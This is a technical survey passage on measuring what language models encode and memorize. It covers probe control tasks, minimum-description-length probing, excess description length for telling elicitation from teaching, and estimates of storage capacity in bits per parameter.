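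At each layer, a language model represents each word of a sentence as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property of the word, such as its part of speech, from this vector, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Most of the experiments below probe ELMo, a language model from 2018. Its layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and layers 1 and 2 combine that vector with information from the surrounding words.

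### Control tasks

Researchers often take a probe's accuracy on new sentences as evidence that a layer encodes a linguistic property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that the probe may simply have learned the property during its own training. If the layer's vectors preserve the words, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any labelling of those words.

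Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure this ability. The real task was to give each word in the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of English text, one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might count as a preposition throughout. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorize the tag for each word. Unlike random image labels, these tags also apply to new data, so a probe that has memorized them will be right on any new sentence made up of words from the training set.

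Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's layer 1, a linear probe, which has no hidden layer, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the control tags. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, and its selectivity was 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, did not improve selectivity. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units raised it to 16.6 points, with scores of 97.2% and 80.6%.

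Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on layer 2 (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from layer 1, so a probe there can rely more on memorized tags for individual words.

Later work questioned the design of the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, and the best possible model just memorizes the tags and guesses the most common one for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) extracts the labels by prompting the language model, which scored 74.48% on a control task even though other tests suggested that the prompting method learned little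 by itself. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random tags must be due to the probe alone.

Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a check on probe accuracy. Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut that worries them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning would succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing only a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect discrimination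 is 1.

### Codelengths for probes

Hewitt and Liang had to search by hand for a probe size that gave high selectivity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoided this search by measuring how many bits it takes to send the tags to a receiver who already has the vectors. They used the same text as Hewitt and Liang and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. A uniform code, which uses the same number of bits for every tag, takes over 5,000 kbits for the 950,028 training words.

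Their prequential code, which they call the online code, starts with 0.1% of the tags and retrains the probe each time the amount of data roughly doubles. Their variational code uses a default distribution that favours switching units off, so training also prunes the probe. Each pair in the table lists the value for the real tags first and the value for the control tags second.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, % | Variational code, kbits | Prequential code, kbits |
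|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because a word's vector there doesn't depend on context and so doesn't indicate whether "love" is a noun or a verb. But the random tags took 1.6 to 1.7 times as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The codelengths also clearly separated layers 1 and 2, while the layers' ranking by accuracy changed with the random seed.

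The pruned probes show that the extra bits went into describing a larger model. On layer 1, the probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for the control tags kept 272 and 260. For the prequential code, Voita and Titov measured the model's description length by the prequential regret, which was also several times larger for the control tags.

For the control task, unlike the real one, we know the form of a short solution, which is the table of random tags plus a method for recognizing each word from its vector. The table is equally long for every layer, so the rise from 267 to 612 kbits must come from the difficulty of recognizing words after ELMo has mixed in their context. If a short program could recover the words from layer 2, the probe's description for that layer would be at least 300 kbits longer than necessary.

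Voita and Titov's variational and prequential codes agree closely, although on CIFAR-10 Blier and Ollivier's variational code was about twice as long as their prequential one. Voita and Titov suspect that the particular variational method caused the earlier result. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also uses MDL probing, and updates the probe on batches of ten examples as it encodes the labels.

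### Extracting a property and using it

A short codelength shows that a property is easy to extract, not just that the information is present. Mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another, measures only how much information is present. No processing can increase it, so by this measure a layer is never better than the raw text. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted message in cipher, which contains a lot of information about the enemy's plan even if nobody can read it. Codelength also counts the bits needed to learn to read the message.

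However, a short codelength does not show that the language model uses the property, since the calculation does not involve the model's output. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random matrices and encoded the part-of-speech tags of about two million words. The prequential code took 462 kbits from layer 0, 294 from the random layer 1 and 192 from the trained layer 1. Randomly mixing in the neighbouring words therefore saved 168 kbits, even though the random layers had not learned to use parts of speech.

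For other properties, training matters much more. Encoding phrase labels, such as "noun phrase", took 1,149 kbits from layer 0, 1,081 from the random layer and 570 from the trained one. Comparing the trained network with a random one separates what training added from what the architecture provides. To find out whether the model uses the property, a researcher would have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes.

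### How much data to encode

Whitney and colleagues object that the codelength depends on how many labels Alice sends, so the ranking of two representations can reverse as the dataset grows. In their example, a parity task, each input is 100 random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits at certain secret positions are 1. One representation is the input itself, and the other is a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time.

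With the noisy copy, each label takes 0.469 bits, regardless of how many came before. With the raw input, each label gives a linear equation for the secret positions. A learner that solves these equations needs one bit for each label that the earlier ones don't determine and none for the rest, so the total never exceeds 100 bits. The noisy copy therefore gives a shorter code for 100 labels, at 47 bits compared with about 99. For 1,000 labels, the raw input gives the shorter code, at 100 bits compared with 469 for the noisy copy.

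The ranking of representations also changes with dataset size on real data. Whitney and colleagues encoded part-of-speech tags using each of ELMo's three layers. Converted from natural logarithms, the prequential totals show that layer 0 gave the shortest code for 461 words, at 1.28 kbits compared with 1.46 for layer 1 and 1.47 for layer 2. For 474,838 words it gave the longest, at 133 kbits compared with 76 and 94. On MNIST, features from a network trained on the digits themselves gave the shortest code for 60 images, but features from a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave the shortest for 31,936.

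They propose to fix the quality of the predictor and let the amount of data vary. If L(i) is the expected loss on new data after training on i examples, and ε is the loss that counts as solving the task, the surplus description length (SDL) is

SDL = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over all i from 1 to infinity.

Surplus description length (SDL) is the number of extra bits Alice needs because she has to learn a predictor with loss ε instead of starting with one. In the parity task with ε = 0, the SDL of the raw input is 100 bits, exactly the length of a list that marks each position as secret or not. The noisy copy never reaches zero loss, so its SDL is infinite. For the ELMo tags, with ε set to 0.14 bits per word, the SDL was 4.0 kbits for layer 1 and 10.2 kbits for layer 2. Layer 0 never reached the target loss, so the method gave only a lower bound of 59 kbits.

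SDL removes the dependence on dataset size but introduces a dependence on ε. If a loss of 0.5 bits is good enough, the noisy copy solves the parity task with an SDL of zero, while the raw input needs about 50 bits. But ε is explicit, and a researcher can choose it to suit the application. The measure still depends on the probe and how it learns. Layer 0 is best for coding a few hundred tags, layer 1 for coding many, and layer 2 by Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, so the layer that best encodes part of speech depends on how this is measured.

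### Excess description length

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on examples of a particular task. If the model then does well, it may have learned something new, or the examples may have brought out an ability that it already had. The difference matters for safety because a dangerous ability that needs only a few examples to bring out is easier to misuse. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to tell teaching from eliciting by the number of bits that a model takes in. For n examples, they define the excess description length (EDL) as

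EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*),

where ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on test data. The sum is a prequential codelength in which Alice and Bob both start with the pretrained model. It equals the total loss during the first pass through the data, so ordinary training logs are enough to calculate it. Calculating SDL would require enough data to reach the target loss.

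Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is non-negative on average if no update is expected to increase the loss on new data. Each example is new to the model when Alice encodes it, so its expected code length is the current model's loss on new data. Expected EDL is therefore the sum, over all steps, of the current model's loss minus the final model's loss, and no term is negative if the condition holds. EDL can be negative if the condition fails, which can happen when the learning rate is too high or when training continues for so long that the model memorizes examples and generalizes worse.

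Like the prequential codelength, EDL depends on how fast the model learns, so it is not a property of the final weights alone. Donoway and colleagues see this as an advantage, because training procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information.

### Random labels and parity

EDL is the same as prequential regret except that it subtracts the code length of new labels instead of the training labels. The difference is large for random labels. If a network memorizes n random labels from K classes, its regret is n log₂ K bits, because the final model can encode the training labels in zero bits. New labels still take log₂ K bits each, so its EDL is about zero. The table gives both measures for random CIFAR-10 labels and for the parity task with raw inputs.

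| Bits | 50,000 random labels, 10 classes | Parity, 50 labels | Parity, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prequential codelength | 166,096 | 50 | 100 |
| Training labels, final model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| As many new labels, final model | 166,096 | 50 | 0 |
| Prequential regret | 166,096 | 50 | 100 |
| EDL | 0 | 0 | 100 |

After 50 parity labels, the learner has 50 correct equations, but they don't yet determine the answer for a new input, so EDL is zero. After 200 labels, EDL is 100 bits. EDL therefore leaves out information that will become useful only in combination with later examples, while regret counts it from the start. Yang and colleagues prefer regret as a measure of complexity because it doesn't depend on a test set. The two measures are most informative together about whether a network stores its data or finds a rule, since a large regret with an EDL near zero means that the network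 has stored something that doesn't yet help it predict.

The EDL of zero for random labels depends on the final network spreading its probability evenly over the ten classes for new images. A network that has memorized its training set is often overconfident. If it gives 90% to one class and divides the rest equally, each new random label takes 5.86 bits on average, and EDL is about −127 kbits. Donoway and colleagues argue that EDL stays near zero even with memorization, but part of their argument uses the non-negativity theorem, and such training violates the theorem's condition.

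### Toy models of learning

Donoway and colleagues use several other toy models to show how EDL grows. In one, a task consists of K separate facts. The model knows a fact once it has seen it, and an unknown fact costs Δ bits more to encode than a known one. After n examples, with u = n/K, the expected value is

EDL ≈ KΔ[1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)].

With 1,000 facts of 8 bits each, EDL is about 37 bits after 100 examples, 2,100 after 1,000 and 7,700 after 5,000. It levels off at 8,000 bits, the length of a plain list of the facts. EDL per example rises at first, because each new fact lowers the test loss that is subtracted for every example seen so far. It peaks at about 1,790 examples and then falls, as most examples repeat known facts. Donoway and colleagues treat this rise and fall as the sign of teaching, whereas in elicitation EDL per example falls from the start.

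In another toy model, a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs improves the average loss by only πΔ, so EDL can be low even when a few inputs improve greatly. Answer format can also distort the curve. A model quickly learns to begin with "The answer is", and this early gain may look like progress on the task itself, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the bits of the answer.

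Their account of how one example can unlock an ability is less convincing. They say that a yes-or-no label can carry many bits about which of m rules is correct, even if the label's entropy is at most one bit. But mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 equally likely rules answers "yes" for some input. A "yes" label takes 10 bits to encode and identifies the rule, but it occurs only once in 1,024 times, so the label provides about 0.01 bits on average. A weaker version of the practical point still holds, because if a model is undecided between two complete methods, a single bit can determine which one it uses and improve every later prediction.

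### Eliciting and teaching in language models

Evidence that fine-tuning needs little information predates EDL. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied the random-subspace method of Li and colleagues to RoBERTa, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights. By adjusting about 200 numbers, they reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on the task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. At 32 bits each, those numbers take about 6,400 bits. The labels for the task's roughly 3,700 training pairs take only one bit each, so Alice would have to round the numbers heavily to save any bits by sending them.

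*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses a stricter measure, which excludes what the model could do before fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to 50% of the gap between the pretrained and the fully fine-tuned model. Closing 95% of the gap required training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. These counts exclude the pretrained weights, which Bob must already have.

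*Bits That Count* measured EDL directly and found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its maximum performance. Donoway and colleagues preview arithmetic and reasoning experiments on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in which EDL per token fell steadily for elicitation and rose at first for teaching. When they randomly permuted the labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero.

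The same experiments included adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a model whose other weights stay fixed. Adapters began to do markedly worse than full fine-tuning at an EDL of about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. An adapter with a million parameters would reach this point at 10 to 100 kbits for elicitation and above 1,000 kbits for teaching. Donoway and colleagues have no theory that predicts these values.

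The best evidence that EDL tracks prior knowledge comes from an intervention. Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, and then fine-tuned it on the target task. The information thresholds fell by a factor of 10 to 100, and the curve changed from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. The experimenters knew the model already had the skill because they had taught it. With an ordinary pretrained model, nobody knows whether the skill is already there, and a small EDL could also mean that the task was easy to learn from scratch.

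## What language models memorize

Excess description length can distinguish a learned rule from stored labels, but only for a training set as a whole. Finding out how much of one sentence a language model has stored requires a measure for single items. In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026) define such a measure in bits and use it to estimate how much a model can store per parameter. They released a first version in May 2025 and presented a revised one at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2026.

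### Memorization as bits saved

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) of a text, given the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability p(x) of the whole text x, and encoding x with the model takes −log₂ p(x) bits. If a receiver who has the model can decode x from a shorter message than one who doesn't, the model contains information about x. Morris and colleagues define the memorization of x as the number of bits saved. Their formal definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, but in practice they use codelengths under actual models.

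A model that has learned English grammar also shortens English sentences that were not in its training data. To separate this from storage, the method needs a second model, the reference, which represents what Bob could know about such texts in general. The unintended memorization of x is

bits for x given the reference − bits for x given both the reference and the trained model.

Alice computes the second term with whichever model gives the shorter code, so the difference is never negative. The rest of the saving is generalization, which is information about the source of the text rather than about x in particular.

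Suppose a sentence takes 340 bits under the uniform code, 60 under the reference and 35 under the trained model. The trained model saves 305 bits, of which 25 are unintended memorization and 280 are generalization. If the trained model needed 70 bits, unintended memorization would be zero.

Researchers more commonly test for memorization by extraction, entering the start of a passage and checking whether the model continues it word for word. But a model that correctly completes "17 × 23 =" may have calculated the answer, and one that gets a few words of a passage wrong may still have stored most of it. Counting bits handles both cases if the reference is good.

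### How much fits in a parameter

For ordinary text, nobody knows the true probabilities, so the split between memorization and generalization depends on the choice of reference. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on strings of tokens drawn independently and uniformly at random. No string contains information about another, so the models have nothing to generalize from, and the uniform code is the best possible reference. Any bits a model saves on the training strings relative to that code must come from memorization, as with random image labels.

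Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement with strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits under the uniform code, so each string takes 704 bits. If a trained model encodes a training string in 104 bits, it has stored 600 bits of that string. As a check, they scored 1,024 strings the model had never seen, and the saving over the uniform code was always below 0.25 bits per string.

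Researchers measure a model's capacity by training copies of it on larger and larger sets of strings. The number of stored bits grows with the dataset, then levels off at the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on random strings and text. The models had between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. Capacity was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, averaging 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and 3.83 for those trained in float32, a 32-bit format. At 3.51 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters can hold about 5,000 of the 704-bit strings.

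Unlike most data, random strings have a shortest description whose length we know almost exactly, because the counting argument shows that a plain listing is nearly always close to it. Listing 3.51 million random bits takes 3.51 million bits, while a million-parameter network trained only to store them takes 16 million if its weights are written out in full at 16 bits each. The gap is about 12.5 million bits, and the network uses only 22% of its space for data. In float32 it uses 12%.

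Going from 16 to 32 bits per weight doubles the size of the network but raises its capacity by only 9%, so something other than the number format must limit how much training can store. Bob could recover most of the bits beyond that capacity by retraining the network, as with the image classifiers, so they are not information about the data.

### From storage to generalization

Morris and colleagues then trained models on increasing amounts of real text, with another language model as the reference. Unintended memorization grew with the amount of text until the models reached their capacity. Unintended memorization fell with still more text, and the models began to generalize.

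The training loss leaves out the L(H) term of the two-part code, so a network with spare capacity can store a passage without increasing the loss. Once the network is full, storing one thing means giving up another. Suppose 1,000 bits of capacity can hold either 1,000 bits of a single passage or a regularity that saves one bit in each of a million passages. Storing the passage lowers the total loss by at most 1,000 bits, while storing the regularity lowers it by a million. A limit on model size can therefore partly replace the missing L(H) term, as long as gradient descent can find the regularity.

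The same turning point appears in the test loss. In double descent, test error falls as models get larger, rises to a peak, and then falls again. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the peak is near the interpolation threshold, the size at which training error first reaches zero. The result is highly sensitive to noise at this size because very few settings of the weights fit the training data, whereas larger models have many that fit. Adding data while keeping the model the same can also cross the threshold. Morris and colleagues express the threshold in bits and find that double descent begins where the information in the dataset exceeds the model's capacity. Theorists can derive the curve exactly for linear regression and some related models, but for deep networks it remains an experimental finding. The threshold in bits is also less precise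 for text than for random strings, because the number of bits in a text depends on how it is encoded.

In the 2025 abstract, "grokking" begins when the model's capacity fills, but the 2026 abstract omits the word. The change makes sense because "grokking" usually refers to delayed generalization during training on a fixed dataset, while the amount of data varies in this work.

A network can also generalize without first filling its capacity. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on arithmetic with remainders. Some generalized at once, even though their estimated capacity was well above the number of bits needed to store the training labels. Song and Ye's explanation is that a model can do this if it finds the rule faster than it memorizes the data. In their experiments with random labels, the time needed to memorize a dataset rose exponentially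 with the fraction of capacity it took up. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes through the data to fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 to fill half.

### Fifteen trillion tokens

Large language models train on far more text than they could store. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the overall figure that Morris and colleagues give, its capacity is 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. This is about 0.002 bits per token, or one bit for every 520 tokens. (The calculation assumes that capacity stays proportional to size beyond the 1.5 billion parameters of their largest model.)

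The training text is much larger than the model's capacity, even when compressed. The best entry in a contest to compress Wikipedia uses about 0.78 bits per character, or about 3 bits per token at four characters per token. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens take 47 trillion bits, about 1,600 times the model's capacity. The model can have stored only a tiny part of its training data, so its ability to predict text in general must come almost entirely from regularities in the text.

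A low average does not prevent a model from memorizing particular texts. A novel of 130,000 tokens takes about 400 kbits at the same rate, so a model of this size could hold about 70,000 novels if it held nothing else. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Llama 3 models had memorized some books about ten times more extensively than the researchers' worst-case estimates. The researchers also reconstructed a highly memorized book from a single opening prompt. Popular books appear many times in training data, in whole or in quotation, and storing a repeated passage lowers the loss every time it occurs.

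The ratio of data to capacity also matters for membership inference, in which someone tries to tell from a model's predictions whether a given text was in its training data. When the dataset is large relative to the model's capacity, the model stores less about each text, so membership is harder to detect. Morris and colleagues fitted scaling laws that relate the success of membership inference to model capacity and dataset size.

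### The choice of reference

The figures for text are less certain than those for random strings because they depend on the choice of reference. In the earlier example, a better reference might encode the sentence in 40 bits instead of 60, which would reduce unintended memorization from 25 bits to 5 without any change to the trained model. A weak reference makes general knowledge look like memorization, and a reference that has stored the sentence can hide real memorization.

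Other measures have the same problem. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on private information in language models, shows that probability-based measures of memorization all compare the model's probability for a text with a baseline, and differ mainly in which baseline they use. The baseline may be a fixed threshold, a file compressor, a general-purpose language model or a model trained without the text.

Even two baselines that both come from training without the text can give different results. Counterfactual memorization compares a model's loss on a string it trained on with the loss of a model that did not train on it. Contextual memorization compares the first model's loss with the lowest loss the second model reaches on that string at any point in training. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that contextual memorization never begins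 earlier or scores higher than counterfactual memorization. Researchers who report that a model has memorized a sentence therefore have to state which baseline they used.

The method also scores each string separately and adds up the results. When the strings are independent, this sum is a lower bound on the information the weights contain about the whole dataset. For example, a network might store only whether two random bits are equal. This gives no information about either bit alone but one bit of information about the pair, which the sum misses. A network could therefore contain more than 3.6 bits per parameter, but no more than the 16 or 32 bits each parameter occupies.

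### Other estimates of capacity

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) made an earlier estimate in *Physics of Language Models* by training models on invented biographies that gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They drew the facts at random from lists of known length, so they could calculate how many bits each fact contained. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities and contained 16 bits, while a birth city was one of 200 and contained 7.6. With 100,000 people, each biography contained about 60 bits of knowledge, including the name, however many words it used. From the models' losses, they calculated a lower bound on the number of bits the models had stored, which was about 2 bits per parameter across many model sizes and designs.

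The networks stored 2 bits of knowledge per weight after about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, and 1 bit after 100 exposures. Rounding the weights to 8 bits after training did not reduce the 2-bit capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7. So even the 8-bit version, which is half the size of the usual 16-bit file, uses 4 bits of storage for each bit of knowledge.

The 2-bit figure is consistent with the 3.6-bit figure because Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, while their models also had to learn to write the biographies' varying sentences and pick out the facts. Irrelevant text can reduce the figure much further. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were "junk", capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, with each fact seen 100 times. Marking the useful passages with a special token cut the loss to a factor of 2. *Hallucination is a Consequence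 of Space-Optimality* (2026) similarly argues that in real models, structured knowledge takes up most of the capacity and leaves little for arbitrary facts.

The replication by Tan and colleagues supports the higher figure for random strings, but shows that it depends on how long the model is trained. When they trained all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters, it stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, and was still improving slightly. Adapters on the same model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Of the small adapters, those attached to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, stored about 50% more than those attached to the attention layers, which combine information from different positions. For larger models they measured only adapters. Small adapters on frozen Qwen2.5 models with 0.5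 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable parameter.

How much a model memorizes also depends on the training objective. Tan and colleagues planted random secrets in the answers to some training examples. An adapter trained directly on the answers stored 92% of the bits of two-digit secrets. An adapter trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers that the model produces itself, stored none. It rarely or never produced a secret by chance, so it received no reward for one.

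Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found a much lower capacity of 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. They used 100,000 random strings of 100 bits each, with each string's frequency inversely proportional to its rank, as with words in a language. In the longer of their two training schedules, the rarest string appeared only about 40 times, so many strings had far fewer exposures than the facts in Allen-Zhu and Li's best runs. They also counted stored bits more crudely. A string counted as 100 bits once the model predicted 90% of it correctly, although a string that barely passes may account for as few as 53 bits, and strings below the threshold counted as zero.

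In the same experiments, networks learned something general even from random data. After 40,000 steps, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time, and the largest one-layer model memorized some new strings after a single presentation. The attention layers had learned a reusable way to represent any string, while the feed-forward layers held much of the information about particular strings. When the researchers combined the final attention layers with the feed-forward layers from before the switch, the network again predicted the old strings better than chance. A count of stored bits does not include this general skill, because the skill does not help the network compress a new string until the network has trained on that string.

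Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies found capacity to be only proportional to size because the networks were poorly trained. They looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could recall all of N random facts. With careful tuning and up to 40,000 exposures per fact, the required width (the length of the network's internal vectors) grew only with the logarithm of N. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew much faster.

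Basareh and colleagues' claim that capacity grows exponentially with width should be read cautiously, because adding facts also enlarged the embedding table, which holds one vector for each entity. The largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. The network had only 4,617 parameters outside the table, and each would have had to hold over 150 bits to store the facts without it. Most of the facts must therefore be in the table, which made up 99% of the parameters. When Basareh and colleagues count all the parameters, they get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets. This is close to the estimate from biographies, and it means that capacity is roughly proportional to the total number of parameters.

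| Work | Random data | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies | Facts, estimated from the loss | 2 (1 with 100 exposures) |
| Morris and colleagues | Token strings | Bits saved | 3.51 to 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights | Token strings | Bits saved | 3.04 to 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA adapters | Token strings | Bits saved | 2.0 to 3.4 (trainable only) |
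| Basareh and colleagues | Facts | Facts, if the model recalls all of them | 2.04 to 2.19 (larger datasets) |
| Song and Ye | Labels | Bits saved | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Binary strings | Strings predicted with 90% accuracy | 0.5 to 1 |

These figures all describe what particular training procedures achieved, not constants of the architecture. This matters when researchers use capacity to infer something else. For example, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which aims to estimate the size of closed models from the facts they can recall, cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Without calibration on models of known size, that range alone would make the estimate uncertain by a factor of two.

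In principle, a network might store much more than training achieves. Basareh and colleagues cite a theorem by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer can memorize N facts with about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. A million random yes-or-no facts would then need only about a thousand parameters, but each parameter would have to hold about a thousand bits. With 16-bit parameters, storing the facts would take at least 62,500 parameters, however the network was trained or constructed. At the 3.51 bits per parameter that gradient descent achieved on random strings, it would take about 285,000.

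## Shortening the weights of language models

Language models can store about 3.6 bits of random data per parameter, but a model trained on ordinary text may use much less of that capacity. Finding a description of the trained model that is shorter than its file of weights can put an upper bound on how much it uses. The length of this description also determines whether the model compresses text at all.

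### Counting the weights

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, but it also compressed images and audio more than specialized formats did, reducing patches of photographs to 48.0% (58.5% for PNG) and recorded speech to 21.0% (30.3% for FLAC).

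These figures don't include the size of the model. Bob needs Chinchilla's weights to decode the text, and at 16 bits each they take 140 gigabytes, so the full message is 140 times as long as the text it conveys. Chinchilla's training data also included Wikipedia, so some of the bits missing from the encoded text may be in the weights. Ordinary file compressors hardly shrink weights. On a transformer with 38 million parameters, gzip reduced the weights to 92% of their original size, and the stronger LZMA2 reduced them to 89%.

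Much smaller models do compress the gigabyte even when their weights are counted. A transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on the first tenth of the text, compressed all of it to 17.0% of its original size, or 17.7% with the weights. Delétang and colleagues found that each amount of text has a best model size, beyond which extra weights take up more space than they save. Chinchilla's encoding is shorter than the small transformer's by 8.7% of the text's size, so Alice would have to send about 1.6 terabytes of similar text before using Chinchilla made her total message shorter, weights included.

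Language models train on terabytes of text. For a given amount of computation, training reaches the lowest loss with about 20 tokens per parameter, and researchers call models trained this way compute-optimal. Sending such a model's weights at 16 bits each adds 0.8 bits per training token. If the text itself takes about 3 bits per token, the total is 3.8 bits, compared with 15.6 bits under the uniform code for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A compute-optimal model therefore compresses its own training text even if Alice sends every weight in full. How many of those 0.8 bits she needs is still an open question.

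### The loss from a single training pass

Alice can avoid sending the weights by using a prequential code. As in fine-tuning, its length is the sum of the losses on each batch just before the model trains on it. Large language models usually see most of their training text only once, so Alice can calculate this sum for the whole training set from the training log. Bob has to repeat the whole training run to decode the message.

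The prequential regret is the part of the prequential codelength due to the model. It equals the total prequential codelength minus the codelength of the text under the final model. The two-part code consists of the file of weights and the text encoded with the final model, so the prequential code is shorter only if the regret is smaller than the file of weights.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, estimated the regret from the scaling law for language models, an empirical formula in which a model with N parameters has a loss of about E + A/N^α + B/k^β after k tokens. The first two terms don't depend on k, so they cancel when we subtract the final loss. After D tokens, what is left is

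Σ B(k^(−β) − D^(−β)) ≈ B · β/(1 − β) · D^(1−β).

With β = 0.37, ten times as much text gives only 4.3 times as much regret. In compute-optimal training, the number of parameters grows in proportion to the amount of text, so the regret per parameter falls as models get larger.

They also calculated the regret directly from the training losses of Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. The fitted regret was about 600,000 × √N bits for a model with N parameters, which is 19 bits per parameter at one billion parameters and 7 bits at 6.9 billion. At the smaller size, the prequential code is slightly longer than a message listing all the 16-bit weights. The regret would fall below 4 bits per parameter only at 20 to 30 billion parameters, which is beyond the range of the fit.

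The 2025 paper goes too far in treating the regret as an upper bound on the model's Kolmogorov complexity. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the regret is the difference between two upper bounds. If the final model's code for the text is longer than necessary, too much is subtracted, and the regret can be lower than the true complexity.

### Volume in place of parameter count

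Sending the weights with less precision also shortens the message. In classical theory, each parameter takes about ½ log₂ n bits for n examples, as the coin's bias did, so a model with d parameters takes about (d/2) log₂ n bits. A compute-optimal model with a billion parameters trains on roughly ten million passages of 2,048 tokens, so the formula gives 11.6 bits per parameter.

Neural networks don't meet the conditions for this formula because many settings of the weights compute the same function. A sender who wants to convey the function shouldn't have to choose among them. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) derives a replacement using singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for such models.

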